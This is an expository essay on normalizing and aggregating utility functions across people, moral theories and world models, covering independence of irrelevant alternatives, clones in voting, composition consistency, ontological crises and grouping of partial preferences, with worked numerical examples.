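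Peitler's proof for two parties resembles Nash's. We choose units that make each party's best option worth 1, and call the largest available sum 1 + x. We consider a symmetric problem with the options (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, x) and (x, 1). Efficiency and symmetry select the last two. An expected-utility maximizer is indifferent to randomizing between equally good options, so every gamble on these two is also optimal once gambles are available. Together these gambles cover every efficient pair with a sum of 1 + x. The original problem fits inside the enlarged one, and each party's best option is worth 1 in both, so removing the added options leaves exactly the options with the largest sum as optimal.

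### Sources with different beliefs

These theorems assume that the sources agree on the probabilities, but Brandl lets them disagree. His rule sets the combined agent's belief to the average of the beliefs of all sources that aren't indifferent between all options, and its utility function to the sum of their range-normalized utilities. One of his examples has two states of the world and three outcomes, a, b and c. Act f leads to a in the first state and b in the second, while act g always leads to c.

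| | Chance of first state | a | b | c | Act f | Act g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second person | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Brandl's rule | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |

The second person prefers f and the first is indifferent, so strong Pareto ranks f above g. But both people like f only because each expects it to lead to their own favourite outcome. If they agreed on a probability for the first state anywhere between 20% and 90%, both would prefer g. Brandl's rule chooses g.

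To allow this, Brandl replaces the Pareto condition with a weaker one. Suppose the group is indifferent between two acts, and someone who was indifferent to everything acquires preferences. The group must then adopt that person's preference between the two acts, but only if the person and the group agree on how likely each act is to lead to each outcome. Brandl combines this with independence of redundant acts and four milder conditions: the group must be indifferent when everyone is, nobody may impose their beliefs on it, its preferences must change continuously with its members', and the members must count equally. For three or more people and four or more outcomes, only his rule satisfies all six conditions.

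The independence condition gives each person's utility, scaled from 0 to 1, a fixed weight. Without this condition, the weight could depend on what that person wants. Anonymity then makes the weights equal. Anonymity is less attractive for beliefs than for values, though. Brandl's rule averages people's beliefs, but few of us would simply average the forecasts of a meteorologist and a passer-by who disagree about rain.

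### Leaving out dominated options

None of these theorems prevents D from changing the winner if D is in the set used to fix the scale. Gonczarowski and Segev avoid the problem by taking each source's best and worst values only from the Pareto frontier, which contains the options and gambles that nothing dominates. They then measure an option's inefficiency by how far its average normalized utility falls below the highest available average.

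This method can be applied to the first example if 11 people with u's preferences and 9 with v's replace the weights. B dominates both C and D, so the frontier is A, B and the gambles between them. Everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1 whether or not D is on the list. A has an inefficiency of 0, B of 0.1, C of 0.46 and D of 0.875, so A wins with or without D. Nobody has to decide whether the list should include disasters such as the death of the whole population, as long as something else dominates them.

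Gonczarowski and Segev prove that six conditions determine this measure, apart from its overall unit. The measure must satisfy Pareto and anonymity, and a gamble's inefficiency must be the average inefficiency of its possible results. Some option must have an inefficiency of zero. Copying the whole situation, people included, must leave the differences in inefficiency between options unchanged. Under their version of IIA, removing options must also leave those differences unchanged, provided every person's best option and worst undominated option keep the same value for that person.

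Even with the proviso, a losing option can change the result. If we replace D with an option E, worth −1 on u and 1.1 on v, E has the highest value on v, so it isn't dominated, and it doubles u's range. B then wins with 0.684, against 0.55 for A and 0.45 for E, whereas A would win without E.

The change can also be abrupt. Suppose E is worth −1 to u and exactly 1 to v. B then dominates E, and A wins by 0.55 to 0.45. If E's value to v rises to 1.01, E joins the frontier, and B wins by about 0.72 to 0.55. The result under ordinary range normalization doesn't jump here, because E stretches u's range in both cases. The measure removes the influence of options that are bad for everyone, but a tiny change in an option's value can decide whether it counts as bad for everyone, and that can change the result. Someone trying to rig the outcome would have to find an option that scores highly on at least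 one source, which is harder than inventing an option like D.

### Is independence worth having?

Arrow defended his condition with the case of a candidate who dies after the voters have filed their rankings. He thought we should delete the name from every ballot and count the rest. Pearce agrees that if a losing candidate dies, the winner should stay in place. But if the winner dies, he would still use how voters ranked the survivors against the dead candidate, because those rankings are evidence about the strength of the voters' other preferences. Arrow's example is persuasive as a case for menu independence, but it gives us little reason to ignore this evidence. Normalizing over all possible options preserves menu independence and still uses the evidence.

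Pearce also argues that a rational observer has to violate pairwise IIA. His observer wants to do well by a group of people but knows only how they rank the options. She considers every way the options might feel to them. Given a reported set of rankings, she adds up her valuations of each option across the possibilities that fit those rankings, and orders the options by their totals. She never goes against a unanimous preference, and she treats the people alike. Her method satisfies Arrow's other conditions, so his theorem implies that it violates pairwise IIA.

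Pearce acknowledges that the mathematics is all Arrow's and that he is only reinterpreting it. The reinterpretation is still useful because it shows that an observer can ignore the excluded information only by giving up something she has better reasons to keep, though it doesn't establish how much weight the information deserves. Pearce also thinks it doesn't count against Nash's condition, because a bargaining problem supplies utilities and not just rankings.

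The judgement of Solomon, an example Pearce credits to Piotr Dworczak, shows how a losing option can be informative. Two women claim a baby, and Solomon proposes cutting it in half, which he never intends to do, only to learn from their reactions. Both women rank keeping the baby first. The first would rather see the other woman have the baby than see it die, and the second would rather see it die, so Solomon gives the baby to the first. If the women swapped opinions about cutting the baby in half, he would give it to the second, even though each would still prefer to have the baby herself. Pairwise IIA doesn't allow his choice between the women to depend on those opinions.

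Sen was more doubtful about inferring strength of preference from the positions of other options. Many options may happen to fall in a small gap between x and y, while a large gap may be empty. This objection is serious for the Borda count, which measures a gap by the number of options inside it. It matters much less for range normalization, which ignores how many options lie between the extremes, but whose weakness is the choice of those extremes.

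Greaves and Lederman know of no positive argument for IIA that applies to extended preferences. They dismiss the usual argument from voting theory, that people can manipulate procedures that violate IIA, because they are asking what makes people better off, not how to count reported votes. The argument is harder to dismiss for an AI that learns values from what people tell it, because a person could exaggerate their opinion of a losing option to gain influence over the choice among the others.

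Yudkowsky's auction, from the discussion of *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, offers a different reason to let losing options count. People in the auction can use their equal budgets to block options. If E is available, u's source has to spend part of its budget on stopping E and has less left for promoting A, which plausibly explains why u's influence over the choice between A and B shrinks. This reasoning doesn't apply to D, because v's source prefers B to D, so nobody would bid for D and u's source wouldn't have to spend anything to stop it. The auction therefore supports counting options that are a real threat to somebody, which is closer to Gonczarowski and Segev's scale than to ordinary range normalization.

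## Should adding a copy of an option change the result?

A losing option can reasonably affect the result if it is a real threat to somebody. A copy of an option already on the list poses no such threat, because it gives nobody anything new to gain or fear. Yet many procedures give a different answer when someone adds a copy, and copies are often easy to make. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) mentions votes on drafts of a text, where anyone can submit a near-duplicate, and rankings of AI models, where a developer can enter a second version with slightly different fine-tuning.

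### Clones in elections

In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, the Democrat Charles Martin won with 116,677 votes. Joe Dunne, the Republican nominee, received 86,923. Peter Zimmerman, who had narrowly lost the Republican primary to Dunne and then ran as an independent, received 95,519. Together, the two Republicans received far more votes than Martin.

In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman defined a set of clones as a group of candidates that every voter ranks together, with no other candidate in between. Voters may still prefer one clone to another. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether one of the clones wins, or whether any candidate outside the group wins.

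Plurality voting fails this test because an option and its copy split their supporters' first-place votes. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), 62 voters prefer *a* to *b* and 38 prefer *b* to *a*. If a copy of *a* takes first place on 34 of the 62 ballots, *a* keeps 28 first-place votes and *b* wins with 38.

Under the Borda count, a clone can help the original. Suppose the same 100 voters face a second version of b, which they all rank just below b. Each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it, so a gets 124 points, two from each of its 62 supporters. But b gets 138, two from each of its 38 supporters and one from each of the other 62 voters, so b wins. *Obvious Independence of Clones* proves that enough clones can overturn any Borda victory if at least one voter prefers the loser. If 99 voters prefer a and one prefers b, b needs 99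 clones to win.

According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), the single transferable vote was the only well-known rule Tideman examined that passed his test. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. Schulze's method, a later rule based on majority comparisons, also passes.

A rule can pass and still elect the wrong member of a group. Berker and colleagues give this example, in which a₁ and a₂ are clones:

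| | 3 voters | 2 voters | 4 voters | 3 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a₁ | a₂ | b | c |
| Second | a₂ | a₁ | c | a₂ |
| Third | b | b | a₂ | a₁ |
| Fourth | c | c | a₁ | b |

The single transferable vote eliminates a₂, then c, then b, and elects a₁. But nine of the twelve voters prefer a₂ to a₁.

Composition consistency is a stronger requirement that prevents this. To test a voting rule, we first apply it with each set of clones treated as a single candidate, then apply it again within the winning set. The rule is composition-consistent if this always gives the same result as applying it once to all the candidates. In the example, the set of a₁ and a₂ wins the first stage and a₂ wins the second, so the single transferable vote is not composition-consistent.

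Berker and colleagues prove that every composition-consistent rule is independent of clones, and that Schulze's method isn't composition-consistent. They show how to convert any neutral rule into a composition-consistent one by applying it first to the largest sets of clones and then to the smaller sets inside them. The conversion preserves anonymity, but under the converted rule, moving the winner up one voter's ranking may make it lose, because the move can break up a set of clones.

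They also prove that no anonymous rule that returns rankings can be composition-consistent. Ties cause the problem. For example, if two voters rank three candidates abc and cba, every pair of candidates is tied. If the rule reports ties by listing several strict rankings, grouping a with b gives abc, bac, cab and cba, but grouping b with c gives abc, acb, bca and cba. A procedure that can give all three candidates the same utility avoids this conflict.

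### Copies in a sum of utilities

When sources supply utilities, we can define clones more strictly, as options that each source values equally. Armstrong's "cloning indifference" requires that adding or removing such a copy not change the result. Exact clones have equal totals in any weighted sum, so it doesn't matter which of them an agent picks.

We can run the test on the sources from the first worked example, with equal weights. Source u gives A, B and C the utilities 1, 0 and 0, and source v gives them 0, 1 and 0.2. We then list B twice.

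| Normalization | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 2.12 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.20 |
| Max-mean | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 2.22 |
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under variance normalization, copying B makes B lose. The copy adds another 0 to u's list, which reduces u's standard deviation from 0.471 to 0.433 and gives u more influence. v now has two options at the top of its scale and two near the bottom, so its standard deviation rises from 0.432 to 0.456 and it loses influence.

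Max-mean normalization has the opposite problem. The copy raises v's mean from 0.4 to 0.55, so the distance from v's mean to its best option shrinks and v counts for more. Adding more copies can increase a source's influence without limit. If we list A ten times alongside B and C, A's total rises to 6, while B's is 1.11.

Range normalization is the only one of the five normalizations compared in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* whose result stays the same when an option is copied. It uses only the maximum and minimum values, and a copy adds no new values. Copying an option can change the result of any rule that averages over options, because the copied option's value is counted an extra time.

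Deleting duplicates before taking averages would handle exact copies, but real options, such as reworded responses in a reward model's training data, are often only near-clones. Suppose we use variance normalization and v assigns 1 to the first version of B. If v also assigns 1 to the second version, we delete it and B wins, but if v assigns it 0.999, we keep it and A wins. Range normalization has no such jump, because a near-clone can move a source's best or worst value only slightly.

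Range normalization still fails Tideman's broader test. In the earlier example where adding option D made B win instead of A, source u ranks A above B, C and D, and source v ranks A below all three, so B, C and D are clones in Tideman's sense. This failure is less troubling than a failure on exact copies, because D is twice as far below A on u's scale as B is. Rankings omit that difference, but it may be a good reason to treat D as more than another version of B.

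### Giving each option a size

The main way to keep copies from changing averages is to use a measure, which assigns each option a size. If we divide an option into several, their sizes must add up to the size of the original. Suppose A, B and C each have size 1/3. When we list B twice, each version gets size 1/6, and the weighted means and variances don't change. Under variance normalization, B wins by 2.31 to 2.12 with or without the copy.

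MacAskill uses the same fix for moral theories that only rank options. His 2016 rule gives an option a Borda score on each theory, equal to the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. It then multiplies each score by the decision-maker's credence in the theory and adds the results.

He illustrates the problem with a case he credits to Graham Oddie. A runaway train is heading towards five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train towards one person, or push a large man onto the track to stop it.

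| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 40% | Flick, push, do nothing |
| Simple Kantianism | 30% | Do nothing, then flick and push tied |
| Sophisticated Kantianism | 30% | Do nothing, flick, push |

Flicking the switch scores 0.5, doing nothing 0.4 and pushing −0.9, so Sophie should flick the switch. Now suppose she can flick it to the left or to the right, with the same effect. Each way of flicking still scores 0.5, but doing nothing rises to 0.6, because the two Kantian theories now rank it above three options instead of two. The rule now favours doing nothing and letting five people die, although the only change is that the switch can move in two directions.

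With a measure, an option's score is the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If the three original options each have size 1/3, flicking scores 0.167 and doing nothing scores 0.133. Dividing flicking into two options of size 1/6 each leaves both scores unchanged. The measure also works with infinitely many options. If the options below x have sizes 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, their total size is 1/2.

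In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill told Muehlhauser that the idea came from Owen Cotton-Barratt. He guessed that voting theorists hadn't proposed it because it seems obvious that every candidate has the same size. For real elections he prefers Schulze's method, which is independent of clones and doesn't require a measure.

He rejects that method for moral uncertainty because becoming more confident in a theory can make the result worse according to that theory. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that this can happen under any rule that chooses an option whenever it beats every other by majority, just as under such rules a voter can gain by staying home. The Borda rule avoids this problem, but they define its scores by counting options. Without a measure, this version of the rule gives different answers for the one-way and two-way switches.

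### Who chooses the measure?

Once we fix a measure, it no longer matters how many ways of flicking the switch we list, but the result still depends on the measure. In Sophie's case, flicking wins only if pushing the man has a size above 2/7. At 1/3 she should flick, and at 1/4 she should do nothing. A larger size for pushing helps flicking more than it helps doing nothing. Theories with 70% of her credence rank flicking above pushing and none rank it below, whereas 60% rank doing nothing above pushing and 40% rank it below.

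The example with u and v has the same problem. Giving B a size of 1/2, and A and C 1/4 each, has the same effect as listing B twice and counting every entry equally. Someone still has to decide whether B counts once or twice. With sizes, though, nobody can change that decision later by rewording B.

MacAskill leaves the choice of measure open. His candidates include a uniform measure over the possible positions and velocities of all particles, a measure based on how briefly each possible world can be described, and the decision-maker's own prior probabilities. In practice he would rely on our intuitive sense that "drinking tea tomorrow" covers more possibilities than drinking it with the left hand at 3pm. Armstrong suggests that a probability distribution over policies might reflect their complexity. A commenter on his post favoured variance normalization because an AI could estimate it by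 sampling policies, but choosing how to sample them means choosing a measure.

Christian Tarsney objected in 2019 that no natural measure seems to keep irrelevant facts about the situation from affecting the result. Suppose an option's size reflects the number of physical ways to carry it out. A wider footbridge might give Sophie more ways to push the man and raise the size of pushing from 1/4 to 1/3. The recommended option would then change from doing nothing to flicking the switch, although the bridge's width is irrelevant under all her moral theories. Any such measure first requires deciding what counts as one option. Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* treats an option as a list of its non-normative properties but leaves open which properties should distinguish one option from another.

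His other objection is that the Borda rule treats rankings as if they contained strengths of preference. With a measure, a theory's preference for one option over another counts for more if the options ranked between them have a larger total size. Suppose a theory with 99% credence ranks A just above B, and a theory with 1% credence ranks B far above A. If the options between them have a total size of 0.001 on the first theory and 0.5 on the second, B wins, because 0.01 × 0.5 is larger than 0.99 × 0.001. The measure in effect gives the theories the common unit they lacked. MacAskill recognizes the problem in a version of his rule that scores options against all possible alternatives, including unavailable ones. He thinks this version gives wrong results because it creates strengths of preference where the theories supply none.

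We could instead derive the measure from the sources' own preferences. Another commenter on Armstrong's post suggested setting each policy's size to the probability that a randomly chosen theory ranks it first. In the example with u and v, A and B each have size 1/2, and C has size 0. Under variance normalization, A and B tie at 2, and they still tie if we add a copy of B and divide B's 1/2 between them.

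But this measure can jump when a source's favourite changes. Suppose we add an option E, worth −1 to u and 0.99 to v. B is still v's favourite, so E has size 0. If E's value to v rises slightly, to 1.01, E takes over B's size. This doubles u's standard deviation and so halves u's influence, and B now beats A by 1.98 to 1.

Nehring (2018, *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*) applies the same weights to rankings. An option's score is the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers it to the favourite of another randomly chosen voter, with half credit if the two options are the same. In the earlier Borda example, the second version of b is nobody's favourite, so it has no weight and a wins, as the majority wants. Nehring also considers weights from maximal lotteries, which are lotteries over the options that no other lottery beats by expected majority margin.

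Nehring's rule handles clones that are tied with one another by majority, but not every set of clones in Tideman's sense. Suppose 51 voters rank three options abc, 30 rank them bca, and 19 rank them cba. No voter ranks a between b and c, so b and c are clones. Without c, a beats b by 51 to 49. With c, b wins with a score of 0.554 to a's 0.505. Nehring proves that such failures are unavoidable if the weights change continuously with the votes and every voter's favourite gets some weight. He defends the result because b does better than a against c. In this example, 81 voters prefer b to c, but only 51 prefer a to c. This defence is reasonable when c really differs from b, but it doesn't apply to exact copies.

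Tarsney proposes replacing the scores with the uncovered set, which roughly excludes an option if another option beats it and also does at least as well against everything else. In Sophie's case, doing nothing beats each of the other options by 60% to 40%, so it is the only option left, however many ways there are to flick the switch. Berker and colleagues prove that one version of the uncovered set is composition-consistent. But that version picks a single winner only when one option beats all the others. If the majorities among three options form a cycle, it excludes none of them, even if one majority is much larger than the other two.

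## Should describing the world or the values more finely change the result?

A refinement is a finer description that splits one event, outcome or value source into several. If no source cares about the difference between the parts, the split shouldn't change the result. A refinement can lengthen the list of options even if nobody copies any of them. Suppose an agent will read a proposal and then accept or reject it. If our description mentions that the ink may be black or blue, the agent's two policies become four, because it could accept the proposal in one colour and reject it in the other.

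### Observations that no source cares about

Armstrong proposed two axioms for cases where it makes no difference to any source which of two observations the agent makes. Both require the result to stay the same when one observation becomes impossible and the other takes its place. Weak irrelevance covers cases where the agent could observe nothing else, and strong irrelevance covers cases where it could also make a third observation. Besides ink, *Intertheoretic utility comparison* gives as examples the exact colour of the light from a distant star and the height of the next animal we see.

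Such a detail can change a decision. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and the agent learns which one it is in before choosing action a or b. Source u, with weight 0.4, cares only about the second world, where a is worth 2 more than b. Averaged over both worlds, a policy is worth 1 to u if it picks a in the second world and 0 if it picks b there. The variance of u over all policies, counted equally, is 1/4. Source v, with weight 0.6, prefers b to a by 2 in each world, so the two sources conflict only in the second.

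Now suppose an irrelevant detail divides the second world into two equally likely halves. The agent can pick a in one half and b in the other, which is worth 0.5 to u. A quarter of the policies are now worth 0 to u, half are worth 0.5, and a quarter are worth 1, so the variance falls to 1/8. The standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.354, so variance normalization gives u 1.41 times its former weight.

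| | Second world undivided | Second world in two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of u | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Variance of v | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Weighted gain to u from a in the second world | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Weighted gain to v from b in the second world | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Choice in the second world | b | a |

The weight of v rises by a factor of only 1.15, because its preferences about the first world vary as much as before. Dividing the second world into 100 indistinguishable parts would multiply u's weight by 10, while v's could never rise by more than a factor of 1.41. Anyone can therefore help a source win by dividing up the situations it cares about most.

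The split doesn't change the maximum, minimum or mean. The best policy for u picks a in both halves, and each half contributes 0.5, so the maximum is still 1. The worst policy picks b in both, so the minimum is still 0. Each half has a mean of 0.25, so the total mean is still 0.5. Range and max-mean normalization therefore choose a in the second world both before and after the split. The variance does change, because halving a contribution divides its variance by four. Each half has a variance of 1/16, and the two add up to only 1/8.

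*Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* reports that variance normalization satisfies weak irrelevance but not strong irrelevance. If the agent can observe only ink, splitting the situation into two equal parts halves every source's variance, so their relative weights don't change. Mean difference normalization, which fixes the average gap between two randomly drawn policies, fails even the weak axiom. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0 and 0 to one source and 1, 0.5 and 0 to another. The average gap is 4/9 for both. After an irrelevant split into equal parts, it is 28/81 for the first source and 26/81 for the second, so the second gains about 8% in relative weight.

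A defender of variance normalization could say the problem is how we counted the policies. By counting them equally, we assume that the action in one half is independent of the action in the other. If ρ is the correlation between the two, u's variance after the split is (1 + ρ)/8, which equals the original 1/4 when the agent always does the same thing in both halves. *Statistical normalization methods* weights options by the decision-maker's prior credence in them, and ρ is close to 1 for someone who would almost never act on the colour of ink. This reply works only because the judgement that ink is irrelevant is already built into the prior. Range normalization doesn't require that judgement, because the policies that respond to ink are redundant. Each is equivalent for every source to a gamble between policies that ignore ink, and redundant options never widen the range.

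### When the model of the world changes

Some refinements come from learning that the old description was wrong. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that must keep a region at a particular temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects, its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist in a model. Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid the crisis, but he rejects this because the readings are only a proxy for what we want in the world.

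His solution is to build a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. A new state may correspond to several old states with different probabilities, and its utility is their average utility. He chooses φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model can predict the other's behaviour as closely as possible. The names of the states play no role, as neutrality would require.

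In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four cells. It then learns there are five. A computer search matched the ends of the longer corridor with the ends of the old one, and its middle cell with the old second and third cells at about 50% each. The right end of the longer corridor therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models.

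With several sources, we can translate the values and combine them in either order. An aggregation procedure F passes the test if

F(u∘φ, v∘φ) = F(u, v)∘φ,

where u∘φ is u translated into the new model. The left side refines first and then aggregates, and the right side does the reverse. A sum with fixed weights always passes, because translation only averages utilities, and it doesn't matter whether we average or add first.

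Normalization can break the equality even in the corridor. Suppose u is highest when the agent is at the right end, v is highest when it is in the second cell from the left, and both have equal weight.

| Cell in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| v | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the old corridor, both sources had a mean of 0.25, so their favourite cells tied under max-mean normalization. In the new one, u has a mean of 0.2 and v has a mean of 0.3. Dividing by the distance from mean to maximum gives u's favourite cell a value of 1.25 and v's a value of 1.43, so v's now ranks higher. Aggregating before the translation would have preserved the tie. Range normalization preserves the tie in either order.

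Range normalization fails when a refinement reveals outcomes that are better or worse than anything in the old model. De Blanc's map can't produce such outcomes, because each new state gets an average of old utilities. They appear when people evaluate the new outcomes directly. In the next example, u has weight 0.6, v has weight 0.4, and outcome C turns out to cover two equally likely cases.

| | A | B | C | C₁ | C₂ |
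|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source u | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Source v | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aggregate, then refine | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Refine, then aggregate | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

u averages 0 over C₁ and C₂, so nobody has changed their mind about any gamble in the old model. But C₂ doubles u's range, as the losing option D did earlier, so B wins instead of A. Real cases could be far more extreme. If one source counts lives, and physicists discover that the universe could support a thousand times as many people as we thought, range normalization would give saving one life about a thousandth of its previous weight.

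We could prevent this by fixing the weights permanently. The combined function would then pass the test, but its content would depend on when we fixed the weights. Two developers who learned the same facts could build agents that choose differently if one aggregated people's values before discovering C₂ and the other afterwards. Using prior credences for the options, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do, helps when someone learns which of the familiar possibilities are real, but helps less when the old model could not describe the new possibility.

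### Concepts with more than one successor

Armstrong calls it "model splintering" when the concepts behind a goal break down in a new model. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he places these cases on a continuum from a familiar car in a new colour to a new theory of physics. He also separates pure refinements from corrections. If a gas has only one type of atom, the statistics of bouncing atoms can reproduce the ideal gas laws exactly, so the new model only adds detail. If it has several types, the predictions may differ slightly, which shows that the old laws contained errors.

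The test above assumes that everyone uses the same map, which can fail when an old concept has several successors. Armstrong's example is temperature, which physics now defines through energy and entropy, although how hot something feels is another successor of the everyday idea. Suppose two people with equal weight both want a warm room, but one turns out to care about the thermometer reading and the other about how the room feels. If we refine first, a draughty room with a high reading gets 0.5 because it satisfies one person, and a room that feels warm despite a low reading also gets 0.5. If we aggregate first, the combined function has only one value for warmth, and however we extend it, one of those rooms gets 1 and the other gets 0. Refining first is clearly better here, because aggregating first discards the information about who meant what.

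Sometimes even a single source doesn't determine which successor it should follow. Armstrong describes an AI that gets its reward from images in which smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and others have the word "sad". Once the AI can change the text, the word may no longer match the expression, and the reward could have been about either. In his approach, the AI then produces several candidate rewards. If each candidate enters the aggregation separately, the original source counts as more than one.

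### Splitting a moral theory

Splitting a source's weight between two identical copies doesn't change a weighted sum, since 0.3u + 0.3u = 0.6u. My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the moral theory you have most credence in, is much more sensitive to splitting. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord 2018) describes someone who could kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so the rule requires her to kill. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms, and gives each of them 30%. Both forms require the killing, but the rule now requires her to refrain, because the rival theory has the most credence.

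Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule in 2014 by counting two theories as one if and only if the decision-maker is certain that she will never face a situation where they give different instructions. MacAskill and Ord reply with the case of someone who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which disagree slightly about how much priority to give the worse off. All 98 versions forbid an action that utilitarianism requires. The versions give different instructions in a few rare cases, so they count as separate theories, and the rule tells her to perform the action even though she is 98% sure it is wrong.

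*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) answers this objection with a dilemma. If we think the 98 versions belong together, we need a principle for grouping them, and My Favourite Theory could use that principle too. If we think instead that she should do whatever is most likely to be right, her choices can cycle, as they can when we normalize within the menu, and leave her with an option that every theory ranks below the one she started with.

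This reply defends some versions of the rule against the objection but doesn't make the rule stable. Under the 2014 principle, two forms of utilitarianism count as one theory if the decision-maker is certain that they will never disagree in practice. If she then gives a one-in-a-million chance to a strange case where they would disagree, they become two theories, and the rule can reverse its advice about every other case. Maximizing expected choice-worthiness avoids this abrupt change, provided that the similar theories keep a common unit. Gustafsson also discusses Tarsney's variant, which first adds up theories whose content makes them comparable, then follows the most credible group. This handles the 98 versions well, but the advice still depends on where we draw the boundaries between groups.

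Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory for another reason, which also involves dividing a situation into parts. Suppose someone is split evenly between two theories and expects to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%. She will then choose between an option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory picks the first option whichever way the argument goes. Whichever theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of favouring it, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on each theory. Always taking the second option is better on both theories, and she would choose that plan if she compared whole plans in advance. Gustafsson shows that the Borda rule and variance normalization also have this problem.

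Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 that we spread our credence over narrower moral hypotheses instead of theories. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* replies that this doesn't help justify value comparisons, because the same problem arises for hypotheses. If each has its own arbitrary unit, we still have to decide how to compare value across them.

### Why grouping conflicts with normalization

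Even expected choice-worthiness has trouble with groups if we normalize each group as we would a single source. Take a source u with weight 0.6 and its exact reverse, −u, with weight 0.4. If u is already normalized, and −u has the same unit, they add up to

0.6u − 0.4u = 0.2u.

Now suppose we treat the two as one group with a total weight of 1. The group's utility function is 0.2u. Normalizing it rescales it to u, so the group counts five times as much as its members did separately.

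The same problem affects every rule that chooses a source's unit by looking only at that source's own preferences. Suppose a normalization multiplies u by k and −u by k′, both positive, and their weights are p and q. Separately, they contribute

pku − qk′u = (pk − qk′)u.

If pk is larger than qk′, the group has the same preferences as u, so it normalizes to ku. Its total weight is p + q, so it contributes (p + q)ku. For this to equal the ungrouped contribution, (pk − qk′)u, qk would have to equal −qk′, which is impossible because q, k and k′ are all positive. Grouping can therefore change the result under any normalization that applies to both a value and its reverse.

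Milder disagreements within a group distort the result less. Under variance normalization, the average of two uncorrelated sources with equal weight has a standard deviation of 0.71, so scaling it back to 1 multiplies the group's influence by 1.41. Under range normalization, a group whose members share the same best and worst options keeps its influence, however much they disagree about the other options.

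We could avoid the conflict by normalizing only individual sources, never groups, but then we have to decide what counts as an individual source. MacAskill and Ord say that the "theories" in their framework could also be particular moral considerations, and a person can be treated as one source or as a collection of partial preferences. If someone is torn 60–40 over a question, treating them as one source gives their overall preference full strength, while treating their two opposing desires as separate sources gives it a fifth of that.

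Armstrong faces this decision because his research agenda uses machine learning to group a person's similar partial preferences before normalizing them. For example, a person might want adventure, fear danger and want to save money.

| | Go on an expedition | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Wants adventure (0.33) | 1 | 0 |
| Fears danger (0.22) | 0 | 1 |
| Wants to save money (0.45) | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the three preferences | 0.33 | 0.67 |
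| Sum with adventure and danger as one normalized group | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Adding the three preferences separately keeps the person at home. If the algorithm groups adventure and danger together as risk, the combined preference favours risk and gets the full weight of both. The fear of danger then counts towards going, and the person goes on the expedition.

Armstrong suggests that meta-preferences could help decide the groups. For example, a wish to be free of bias might lead the algorithm to separate biased preferences from unbiased ones. The result would then depend on which meta-preferences the algorithm used to form the groups. This choice can reverse a decision, although he hoped that the many free choices in his method wouldn't matter much.

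A simple repair is to give the group its members' net strength, 0.11, instead of their total weight, 0.55. This requires strengths that we can compare before normalizing. Such comparisons are easier within one person than between people, because one person often has to decide how much danger an adventure is worth. Armstrong considers using such trade-offs to set the weights.

### Copied people and repeated answers

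Splitting a moral theory doesn't create credence, because the parts share the original theory's credence. Nothing similar limits the number of people or recorded preferences. If an interviewer asks about adventure in three ways and records three separate preferences of 0.33 each, the expedition wins 0.99 to 0.67.

Putting the records in a normalized group with a fixed weight of 0.55 would solve this problem, because the group counts the same however many times the interviewer asks. But it also hides the person's fear of danger. We could instead average the group's members without normalizing the result. The net preference for adventure would then start at 0.11 and rise to 0.35 with three records, which isn't enough to outweigh the 0.45 for saving money. With enough repetitions, though, it would approach 0.55, and the expedition would win. To remove the effect completely, we have to recognize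 that the three answers express one preference and divide its weight among them.

It is harder to say whether copying a person should change the result. Once a copy is listed with the same weight as everyone else, anonymity requires the procedure to count it fully. If 51 people prefer A and 49 prefer B, adding three extra identities for B's supporters changes the winner. This is plainly wrong if the identities are fake accounts. But if someone could make exact copies of a person, each with a life of its own, we would have a reason to count them all. We can't distinguish these cases from the profile, because the two lists of preferences are identical.

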